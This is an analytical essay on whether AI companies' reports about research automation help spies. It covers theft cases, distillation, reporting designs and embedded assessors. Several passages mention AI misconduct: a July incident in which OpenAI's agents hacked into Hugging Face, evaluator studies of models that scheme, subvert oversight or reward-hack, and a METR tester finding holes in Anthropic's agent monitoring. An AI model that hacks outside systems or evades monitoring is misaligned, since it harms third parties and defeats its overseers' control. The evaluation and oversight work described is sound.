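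If the staff's account is right, a spy with access to OpenAI's code may already know which projects matter most. That knowledge is also less useful to an intruder who can copy the whole repository, because they don't have to choose between projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material, so a thief who gets in has less need of a report to find the valuable parts.

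### Defenses against states

OpenAI has started to tighten its security. In August it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. In November it announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers from Cathedral Systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

Other companies have also prepared for state espionage, according to a Financial Times account summarized by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Anthropic has recruited from U.S. intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff for risks. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval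 to visit. Most of these measures would hinder a disloyal employee or an inquisitive visitor, but they don't show how well the companies' networks would withstand a state's hackers.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and many insiders, and level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 should stop even those states' top-priority operations.

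According to Fist and colleagues, no commercial AI data center was close to level 5 in August 2026. They judged that well-resourced, state-backed attackers could steal model weights and that AI companies could not stop them. If so, a top intelligence service could probably steal most other secrets too, and would learn far more from a company's files than from its published speedup. But a state that could steal these secrets may not have done so yet, and may therefore know much less than it could.

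### Staff moves and distillation

Rivals can also learn a great deal by hiring people who already know a company's techniques. Suppose five people know a technique and each has a 15% chance of joining a rival in any given year. The chance that at least one joins a rival is 56% within a year and 80% within two. Most prominent moves have been between U.S. companies, though in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist.

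Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, requires only access to the product. Fist and colleagues explain that this lets Chinese companies acquire abilities with very little computing power of their own, because a U.S. company has already paid for the costly reinforcement learning that produced them. Distillation helps less when the student model is much smaller than its teacher. Security flaws can make distillation cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers from the security company Xint move reasoning from one model to another. The flaw could have given a rival better training material.

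A report on research speed would add almost nothing to what a rival can get by distillation, but distillation misses much of what such a report would cover. Distillation copies the abilities of released models, and outsiders can't query a model that a company uses only internally. Once the company releases the model behind its research agents, rivals can distill its skill at coding and running experiments, but the harness and the staff's judgment about how to use the agents stay inside the company. Without such a report, leakage is therefore probably high for the abilities of released models and considerably lower for research automation.

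### How known thieves chose their targets

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented theft of AI secrets, because it went to trial. Ding joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software Google's data centers use to train large models. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer.

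A Chinese start-up was courting Ding when the thefts began, and he later founded his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned Ding's company, as well as the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates.

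Nothing in these accounts suggests that a published report guided Ding. He worked on Google's systems and could see for himself which files described them. China's public policies may have influenced him more than any disclosure by Google. He emphasized to investors that the Chinese government had made AI a priority, and in his application to a Shanghai-sponsored talent program he said he would help China obtain world-class computing power.

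The lawsuits brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also concern people who already knew what was valuable. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Like Ding, he would not have needed a report to find the files. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. A judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it described no misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to revise it.

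Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the board that he had been intimate with a business executive, and The New York Times reported that U.S. intelligence had determined she was gathering information for Beijing (PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026)). PBS News' *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson rejected the claim. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that the company's secrets were compromised (CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang amid allegations*), and by late November Huang was back as president and chief executive (CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*). Even if the allegation is true, a foreign intelligence service would hardly need a report on AI research progress to identify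 the head of the leading AI chip company as a valuable target.

Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, too, looked for a target using OpenAI's internal tools, not anything the company had published. That makes four cases, some of them unproven, with no sign that anyone used a report as a guide. This is weak evidence that reports are harmless. Even if published information guided a quarter of all thefts, there would be a 32% chance that none of four randomly chosen cases involved it.

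The four cases are also a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody noticed, and investigators are more likely to catch careless thieves than competent ones. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the evidence at trial showed Ding's theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A well-run state operation may never be discovered, and it is also the kind most likely to begin with analysts reading everything a company publishes. Most of the known cases involve employees, while a report would mainly help outsiders, who can't see inside the company.

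Nobody could have planned these thefts using the detailed accounts of automated research that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. Ding had finished copying Google's files three years earlier, and the xAI suits date from 2025. These cases therefore also can't show whether such accounts help thieves. Ettredge and colleagues found an association between mentioning trade secrets and later data breaches. This is better evidence because it covers thousands of companies, but few of them resemble a leading AI developer.

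### The Institute for Progress's argument

Fist and colleagues argue that companies could make most information about automated research public without much risk. They think most or all leading developers in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-level technical facts, such as how ability grows with computing power, so publishing these facts is unlikely to change the balance between U.S. companies or between the two countries. Governments and outside researchers would learn the most. Fist and colleagues make an exception for new breakthroughs, especially if foreign companies have no comparable knowledge, and accept that some very sensitive information may be suitable to share only with the U.S. government.

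They defend publishing company-level figures by arguing that the public interest in knowing how far OpenAI or Anthropic has automated its research outweighs the commercial harm. They don't claim that rivals already know this. A reader could therefore accept their argument about industry-level facts and still object to publishing figures for named companies. They would leave publication voluntary and limit legal requirements mainly to how companies manage risks and report incidents.

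Fist and colleagues' first premise is plausible, but they support it only indirectly. It also covers only leading developers. An intelligence service with few AI specialists, or a small company in a third country, might learn something from a fact that is common knowledge at OpenAI and DeepSeek. Some items are also hard to classify. Fist and colleagues treat a formula for how reinforcement learning scales as general science, but it may also be a breakthrough if one company has a more accurate version than the others.

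That makes the exception difficult to apply. A U.S. company can't be sure which of its discoveries its Chinese competitors have already made. DeepSeek has published a lot, but other companies may not have, and an unpublished method can be in use in both countries without either side knowing that the other has it. A company that guesses wrong may withhold a method its rivals already have or publish one they didn't.

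### Why Chinese developers trail

The size of China's lag is a rough check on the first premise. If Chinese developers were much further behind than their shortage of chips would explain, they would probably be missing important knowledge. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models are about eight months behind the frontier and that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. The United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but Chinese companies have narrowed the gap by buying U.S. chips, legally or through smugglers, and by renting them abroad. The White House asserted in July that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

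If developers in both countries had exactly the same techniques, a tenfold shortage of computing power would put the Chinese developers 11 to 13 months behind, assuming past growth rates hold. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, and at that rate they would add another factor of about 2.8 a year. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by 8.5 to 11.3 a year, so a tenfold gain would take 11 to 13 months.

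Chinese developers' chips alone would predict a longer lag than the actual eight months, which suggests that they are not missing much knowledge. Distillation could explain why they are closer than predicted. Fist and colleagues cite a U.S. industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the lead, for a total of about 15. That would still be two to four months less than computing power predicts, and secret techniques could account for some of the difference.

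The calculation is very rough because spending is an imperfect measure of the computing power used in training, and the tenfold figure compares whole countries, whose companies may divide their chips differently. The result also conflicts with another estimate by Fist and colleagues, who expect that raising the U.S. advantage from tenfold to more than a hundredfold would add only "several months" to the lead. This calculation predicts about another year. If computing power matters as little as they expect, the existing shortage explains less of the lag, and missing knowledge could explain more. U.S. companies also have a commercial interest in stressing how much distillation harms them.

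Evidence on how quickly advances spread has a similar weakness. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1. In August, Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Both examples concern abilities, which a rival can match by distillation or a different method without learning the original technique.

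An eight-month lag limits how long a secret can provide an advantage, if rivals will soon find the same thing anyway. But eight months could matter more as automation progresses. At twice the previous pace of improvement, which is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, a company would make as much progress in eight months as it used to make in 16, so a pointer that saved a rival the whole eight months would be correspondingly more valuable.

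### Uneven leaks, rumors and better security

Even if secrets leak constantly, they don't reach everyone equally. A state with an informant inside one company may know nothing about another, and a Chinese developer doesn't necessarily receive what Chinese intelligence collects. The next table shows what the same report might add for three invented readers. For the small company, which has a 5% chance of success with each attempt, the report's full targeting value falls from 22.8 to 3.8.

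| Reader | Chance it already knows the best project | Chance that each attempt succeeds | What the report adds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with an informant inside the company | 90% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Equally capable state without one | 40% | 30% | 13.7 |
| Small company | 10% | 5% | 3.4 |

The small company knows the least but can't do much with what it learns. The report helps the second state most, because that state is skilled enough to steal a project but doesn't yet know which one to steal. So if leading Chinese companies already know something, that shows only that disclosing it adds little for readers who know as much as they do. A public report reaches all three readers, including a state that had been unable to recruit anyone.

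A report can also confirm a rumor. Spies have usually heard something already, from a source who may be wrong. In the example of the ten projects, a rumor that is right half the time gives the spy an expected haul of 18.8, so a reliable report that confirms or corrects it adds 12.7. If the rumor is right 80% of the time, the spy can already expect 26.4 and the report adds 5.1. Confirming a figure that a newspaper has already printed can therefore still help spies, and it helps them more if they doubted the newspaper. A report adds little when it confirms technical details that several former employees have described independently.

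The third reply is that disclosure becomes more dangerous as companies improve their security, because the spy has fewer other ways to identify the best project. This is partly right. Suppose better security lowers the chance that the spy already knows which project is best from 80% to 40%. If nothing else changed, the value the report adds would triple, from 4.6 to 13.7. But the same improvements should also make theft harder. If they cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 30% to 10%, the report adds 4.6 again.

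| | Weak security | Better security |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the spy already knows the best project | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 30% | 10% |
| Expected haul without the report | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Expected haul with the report | 31.5 | 10.5 |
| What the report adds | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The report now accounts for 43% of what the spy can expect to steal, up from 14%, although that total is a third of what it was. A company that has spent heavily on security may therefore see disclosure as one of its largest remaining weaknesses, even though the report adds no more to its expected losses than before. The effect of disclosure also depends on which kind of security improves. Separating projects and restricting who can see them would hide which one matters most, so a report could undo some of that work. Stronger protection of the files would make it less useful to know which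 project to target.

Current security is a poor basis for a reporting rule that might last for years. The weaknesses that OpenAI's staff described would make a report less useful to spies in 2026, but the company is trying to fix those weaknesses. If it succeeds, officials who had relied on leakage to justify a detailed public report would have to reconsider. Security could also get worse, because AI agents that find flaws quickly may help intruders more than defenders.

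### What companies' own announcements suggest

AI companies regularly publish figures that would supposedly attract spies, such as OpenAI's count of agent workdays and Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. Neither company was required to publish these figures at the time. The companies know better than anyone what their rivals could do with the numbers, so their decision to publish is some evidence that headline figures are not very dangerous.

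The companies' willingness to publish these figures would be stronger evidence that the risk is low if they bore all the harm from a mistake. A flattering figure can impress investors and attract researchers, while much of the harm from a theft by a foreign state would fall on the public. The companies may also tolerate a lot of risk. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. OpenAI replied to such criticism that it invests heavily in security and considers protecting its technology a matter of national importance. But if executives do put speed ahead of security, their willingness to publish a number is weak evidence about the danger, because they may be publishing for the benefits.

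Companies' omissions may be more informative. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, and OpenAI described o1's method only in outline. Both made roughly the same distinction as the targeting example, between the size of a gain and the technique behind it. They had commercial reasons to do this whether or not they were worried about spies.

A company that has publicly announced its research speedup will find it hard to argue that giving a regulator the same figure would endanger national security. It has a better argument against publishing the figure on a fixed schedule, because a company that chooses when to publish can withhold the figure in a quarter when a new method doubles its pace. The figure would be most useful then, both to a spy and to a government watching for an acceleration. Withholding it offers only limited protection if the company has announced every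 previous increase, because readers will notice that it is missing.

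## Ways of reporting that expose less, and what each one costs

A company can publish a vaguer version of a figure, publish it later, or show it only to someone who has agreed not to pass it on, instead of publishing it in full or hiding it. The table compares six such designs. Industry totals are another option, but they hide little when so few companies lead the field.

| Design | What a spy can still learn | Where the sensitive details are | What overseers and the public lose |
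|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and risk controls, without techniques | That automation works, and roughly how well | Inside the company | The evidence behind the conclusions |
| Bands instead of exact figures | Which company is far ahead | Inside the company, or with a regulator that has the exact figures | Changes within a band |
| Delayed publication | Facts that change slowly | Inside the company until publication | Early warning |
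| Different versions for different audiences | The public version, and more if a confidential copy leaks | In each confidential copy | The public can't check what officials saw |
| Inspection on company premises, with no copies | Whatever an inspector remembers and reveals | Inside the company | The chance to reanalyze the data later |
| Embedded assessors | What they publish, and what they know if a spy reaches one | Inside the company and in the assessors' heads | The public has to trust the assessors' judgment |

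### Outcomes and controls without techniques

A company can describe what its research agents achieve and how people supervise them without explaining how the agents work. Knowing that two people must approve any change an agent makes to training code, for example, doesn't help a rival build a better model. Much of what Chan and colleagues want governments to collect is information of this kind. In a later paper, they ask how a company decides to give AI research systems wider use internally, how people oversee those systems and what incidents have occurred.

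In the same paper, Chan and colleagues also ask for data that this design would leave out. To judge whether automation could set off a runaway acceleration, they want to know how far computing power, data and slow steps such as training runs limit research. A company that reports this in detail also shows its rivals where to spend money. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of such bottlenecks. The public therefore knows that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but not the reasoning behind that finding.

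A conclusion published without its evidence can also be badly supported. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based only on what Anthropic presented. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Someone who read only the conclusion would not have noticed either error.

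### Bands and delays

Suppose every company reports its research speedup in one of three bands: below 1.5, from 1.5 to 2.5, and above 2.5. Companies at 1.7 and 2.2 would both report the middle band, so a spy couldn't tell which was ahead. In the example of the ten secret projects, knowing which of two companies had the best project added 5.7 to the spy's expected haul. That gain would disappear if both companies reported the same band.

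Readers may lose less than this suggests, because the exact figure is often a rough estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if its twofold estimate for Anthropic had been nearer 1.3 or 3, a range that touches all three bands.

Reporting a band does more harm when a policy depends on a threshold. Anthropic publicly said that its speedup had not yet reached 2, which hid how close its private estimate was. Brinsa points out that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company could report a band along with the probability that it has crossed the threshold, such as 45%. This would clearly warn a regulator while giving a thief almost no additional useful information.

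Delaying a report works best when rivals will soon discover the secret on their own. If they would find a company's method eight months after the company did, an immediate report pointing to it could save them up to eight months. Delaying the report by six months would reduce that to at most two, but the public would also be warned six months later.

A company can also redact sensitive evidence now and release it later. METR finished its work at Anthropic on October 29 and published its findings a week later with the sensitive evidence removed. If Anthropic released that evidence after, say, 18 months, most of it would probably be of little use to rivals, but outside researchers could still check METR's interpretation.

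### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the most developed example of embedded assessment. Its 11-week study of research speed occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that they took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly to analyze data. According to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz, they saw measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each domain, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. That is nearly everything a rival would want to know about Anthropic's strategy.

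Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's published assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. These rights are part of the approach to transparency that METR set out in October. Anyone can read the main conclusions, and a table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but the redacted evidence stays with METR and Anthropic. Even the table is useful to a spy, because it shows which subjects Anthropic considers worth hiding. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

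How much a company needs to hide depends heavily on the subject. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In the study of research speed, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered. Evidence about what is speeding up research often reveals how to train a better model, while evidence that a model misbehaves rarely does.

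On October 15 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoning. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require narrow redactions. On paper, this is a narrower power than the right to remove anything non-public. Anthropic's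 other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

The redactions in the study of research speed have already led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on December 4, writing that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied that day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted there was a case against publication, but argued that this did not rule out showing the report to a committee in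 confidence.

### Reading without copying

Committee members could read the report in Anthropic's offices and leave without a copy, an option neither letter mentions. This would avoid creating another place from which an intruder could steal the report. Toner's suggestion that auditors work on company premises has the same advantage.

Banning inspectors from taking copies protects large secrets better than small ones, because an inspector couldn't memorize a whole training pipeline but could easily remember that a company had moved a third of its chips to research agents. The ban also makes the inspector's job harder. An inspector who suspects an error a month later has to return to check the data, and can't show it to a specialist colleague in the meantime.

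The company could also alter the records between visits. To guard against this, the inspector could keep a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if anyone changes the file, its new hash will not match the inspector's copy.

Inspection is usually part of a system that shows each audience a different amount. Chan and colleagues suggest that some metrics, if they are commercially sensitive or would expose individuals, be shared only with outside auditors or key government decision-makers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues (2026), ranks audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require the auditor to have deeper access, so a spy has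 the most to gain from targeting the auditors who carry out the most trustworthy audits.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. In November the company signed its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four evaluators will assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

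Apollo Research studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

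Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for examining AI systems, has six weeks on site. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit will review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring).

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) describes the program as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the promise.

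The narrow scope reduces what a spy could learn from the assessors. Someone reviewing tests for deception, for example, doesn't need to know how OpenAI divides its computing power. But a company can agree on a scope only around problems it already suspects. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Likewise, an assessor confined to the wrong stage or system could miss the next incident.

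### Assessors as targets

A spy could try to recruit, threaten or hack an assessor, just as they could with an employee. The added risk depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of giving it away in a year. If 200 employees know it, telling six assessors raises the chance of a leak from 86.6% to 87.4%. If only eight employees know it, telling six assessors raises the chance from 7.7% to 13.1%. Security is therefore a stronger reason to withhold a secret from assessors when few employees know it.

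Assessors who visit several companies can also accumulate secrets from each. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so someone who compromised the right METR employees might be able to compare the two leading developers. Some assessors also know how to get past a company's defenses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Until Anthropic fixes them, the employee's notes would be valuable to an intruder.

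Assessors accept various security terms to reduce such risks. METR published its general approach to protecting confidential information in February. METR staff working at Anthropic use company equipment, which should make it easier for Anthropic to record what they open and stop files from leaving. OpenAI's protocol calls for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. If the cool-off periods prevent assessors from moving straight to a competitor, they would block the most common way for secrets to leak.

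These terms also give a company some power over its assessors. An employee who wants to tell an assessor about a safety problem may hesitate if the assessor reads messages on a company laptop. The assessor could keep a separate, secure channel for such conversations, but the company would then be less able to detect a leak.

### One claim in three versions

Suppose a research director tells a company's board, "Research agents doubled our experiment rate using technique T on 30% of our compute." The sentence reveals the size of the gain, the technique used and part of the company's compute allocation. If T is the best of the ten secret projects, publishing the sentence would add the full 22.8 to a spy's expected haul. The company could report the same facts in three ways.

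| Reader | What the company reports | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | "Over the past year, AI agents have increased the number of experiments we complete by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.5. People approve every experiment above a set size. An outside assessor has confirmed this." | Whether the assessor agrees |
| Regulator | "Completed experiments per month have doubled since last year. Research agents and their experiments use between a quarter and a third of our computing power. One method produced most of the gain. It lets agents start small experiments without approval, and our assessor has examined it." | Changes over time, and whether the controls seem adequate |
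| Assessor | The original sentence, a description of T, experiment logs and computing records, all on company premises | Whether T caused the gain, and whether the experiments are still useful |

More experiments don't necessarily mean faster research. Agents might have doubled the rate of experiments by running smaller ones or repeating ones that taught the company little. The assessor can check for this by comparing the logs from before and after the change, which neither the public nor the regulator could do from a single number.

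The regulator learns one fact about T because that fact affects oversight. If a technique lets agents work without approval or makes their reasoning harder for people to read, officials need to know about the risk, even if they never learn how the technique works. A company that redacted every statement about its techniques would hide these risks too.

Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the regulator's copy leaks and a 3% chance that the assessor's knowledge does. The public version adds no exposure if every company publishes the same band. The regulator's copy shows that the best project is one of the five, out of ten, that concern agents. Knowing this is worth 5.7 to a spy, so the copy adds 0.05 × 5.7, or about 0.3. The assessor knows which project is best, which is worth 22.8 to a spy and so adds 0.03 × 22.8, or about 0.7. Together the three versions add about 1, compared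 with 22.8 for publishing the original sentence. Naming T in the regulator's copy would raise the total to about 1.8, which may be worthwhile if the regulator has experts who could notice a danger the assessor missed.

### The case against secrecy

Security specialists distrust any defense that works only while attackers don't know about it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle applies well to the defenses around a research project but less well to the research itself, because a company can replace a stolen key but can't make a rival forget a training method.

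Information about a secret's location falls somewhere in between. If a spy has a 30% chance each year of learning from a talkative employee which team matters most, the chance that the team's importance stays hidden for three years is only 34%. A company that relied on that secrecy would be poorly protected by then, while good access controls would still be working. But protection that lasts a year or two can be worth having in a field where rivals catch up within months.

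Secrecy also protects bad work from criticism. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher expressing personal views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell the competent ones from those who are too friendly with the company. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She accepts that they must redact some intellectual property and that time is limited. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but not the prompts or code it used.

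Cotra also argues that publication helps companies learn safety practices from each other. Private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult, so researchers mostly read each other's public papers and reports, which often lack the detail needed to copy a method. This is a good reason to publish detailed safety work, but it also confirms that competitors read these documents closely. They would probably learn just as much from a detailed account of a faster way to do research.

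Another argument for telling governments more is that they can help guard what they know to be valuable. An intelligence agency that hears of a foreign plan to recruit AI researchers can give a much more useful warning if it knows which teams hold important secrets. The agency needs to know where a secret is held more than how it works. Knowing where secrets are held would also help a spy choose a target, so companies would have to share this information with very few officials.

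The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed an agreement in which the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together and let each other see all their AI research (described in Cotra 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). If it worked, neither country would have any reason to spy on the other's AI companies except to check for cheating. But each would give up every algorithmic secret that gives it a lead, and countries outside the agreement might still steal what the two shared.

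### The dismissals at OpenAI

Most of these designs assume that a company decides what an assessor sees. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust its work depends on, and cites a BBC report that the information included an external organization's analysis of OpenAI's models.

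The three researchers dispute this. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

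Both accounts could be partly right. A company can't protect its secrets if each employee decides alone what to send outside, because someone working for a foreign state could claim the same freedom. But if employees need management's permission to speak to an assessor, the assessor will mostly hear what management wants it to hear. How serious a security breach this was depends on what the researchers shared, whether METR was entitled to see it, and how they sent it. Sending a file over a secure channel to an assessor who is bound to keep it confidential creates little espionage risk, even if the sender skipped a step in company procedure.

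OpenAI's November protocol covers employees' discussions with assessors and dispute resolution, so it could settle some of these questions in advance. To protect both secrets and oversight, a rule might let employees answer an assessor's questions without asking a manager, but only through an approved system. Someone outside the employee's chain of command would decide any dispute.

### Signs of a pretext

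A company can cite security when it mainly wants to avoid embarrassment or regulation. Outsiders can't check the claim against the withheld information, but they can judge how the company argues for it. As with the mosaic argument, a serious objection is specific enough for a regulator to check, such as "this figure would show that a team of five produced most of our gain".

Outsiders can judge a company's case for secrecy by checking whether it has already announced similar figures and by asking who inside the company has access. If thousands of employees can read a document, the company has a weak case for keeping it from an inspector.

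Someone who has seen the full text can check whether the redactions consistently favor the company. If a company publishes every reassuring result and classifies every worrying one as a trade secret, security is probably not the main reason for the redactions. Anthropic does fairly well on this test, because it let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion and disclose that material had been redacted. METR could make this check more informative by reporting whether the redacted evidence was more or less alarming than the evidence it could publish.

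A company worried about theft should be willing to consider ways of sharing that make theft harder, such as a reading room or a later release. In its first reply to Byrne, Anthropic offered neither and didn't mention spies, theft or foreign states. It said the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a legitimate commercial concern, and people who fear a race between AI companies may share it for public-interest reasons. But it is an argument against letting competitors see the report, and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. To refuse the confidential copy on security grounds, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee couldn't keep the report safe, or that even a small chance of a leak would be too great a risk.
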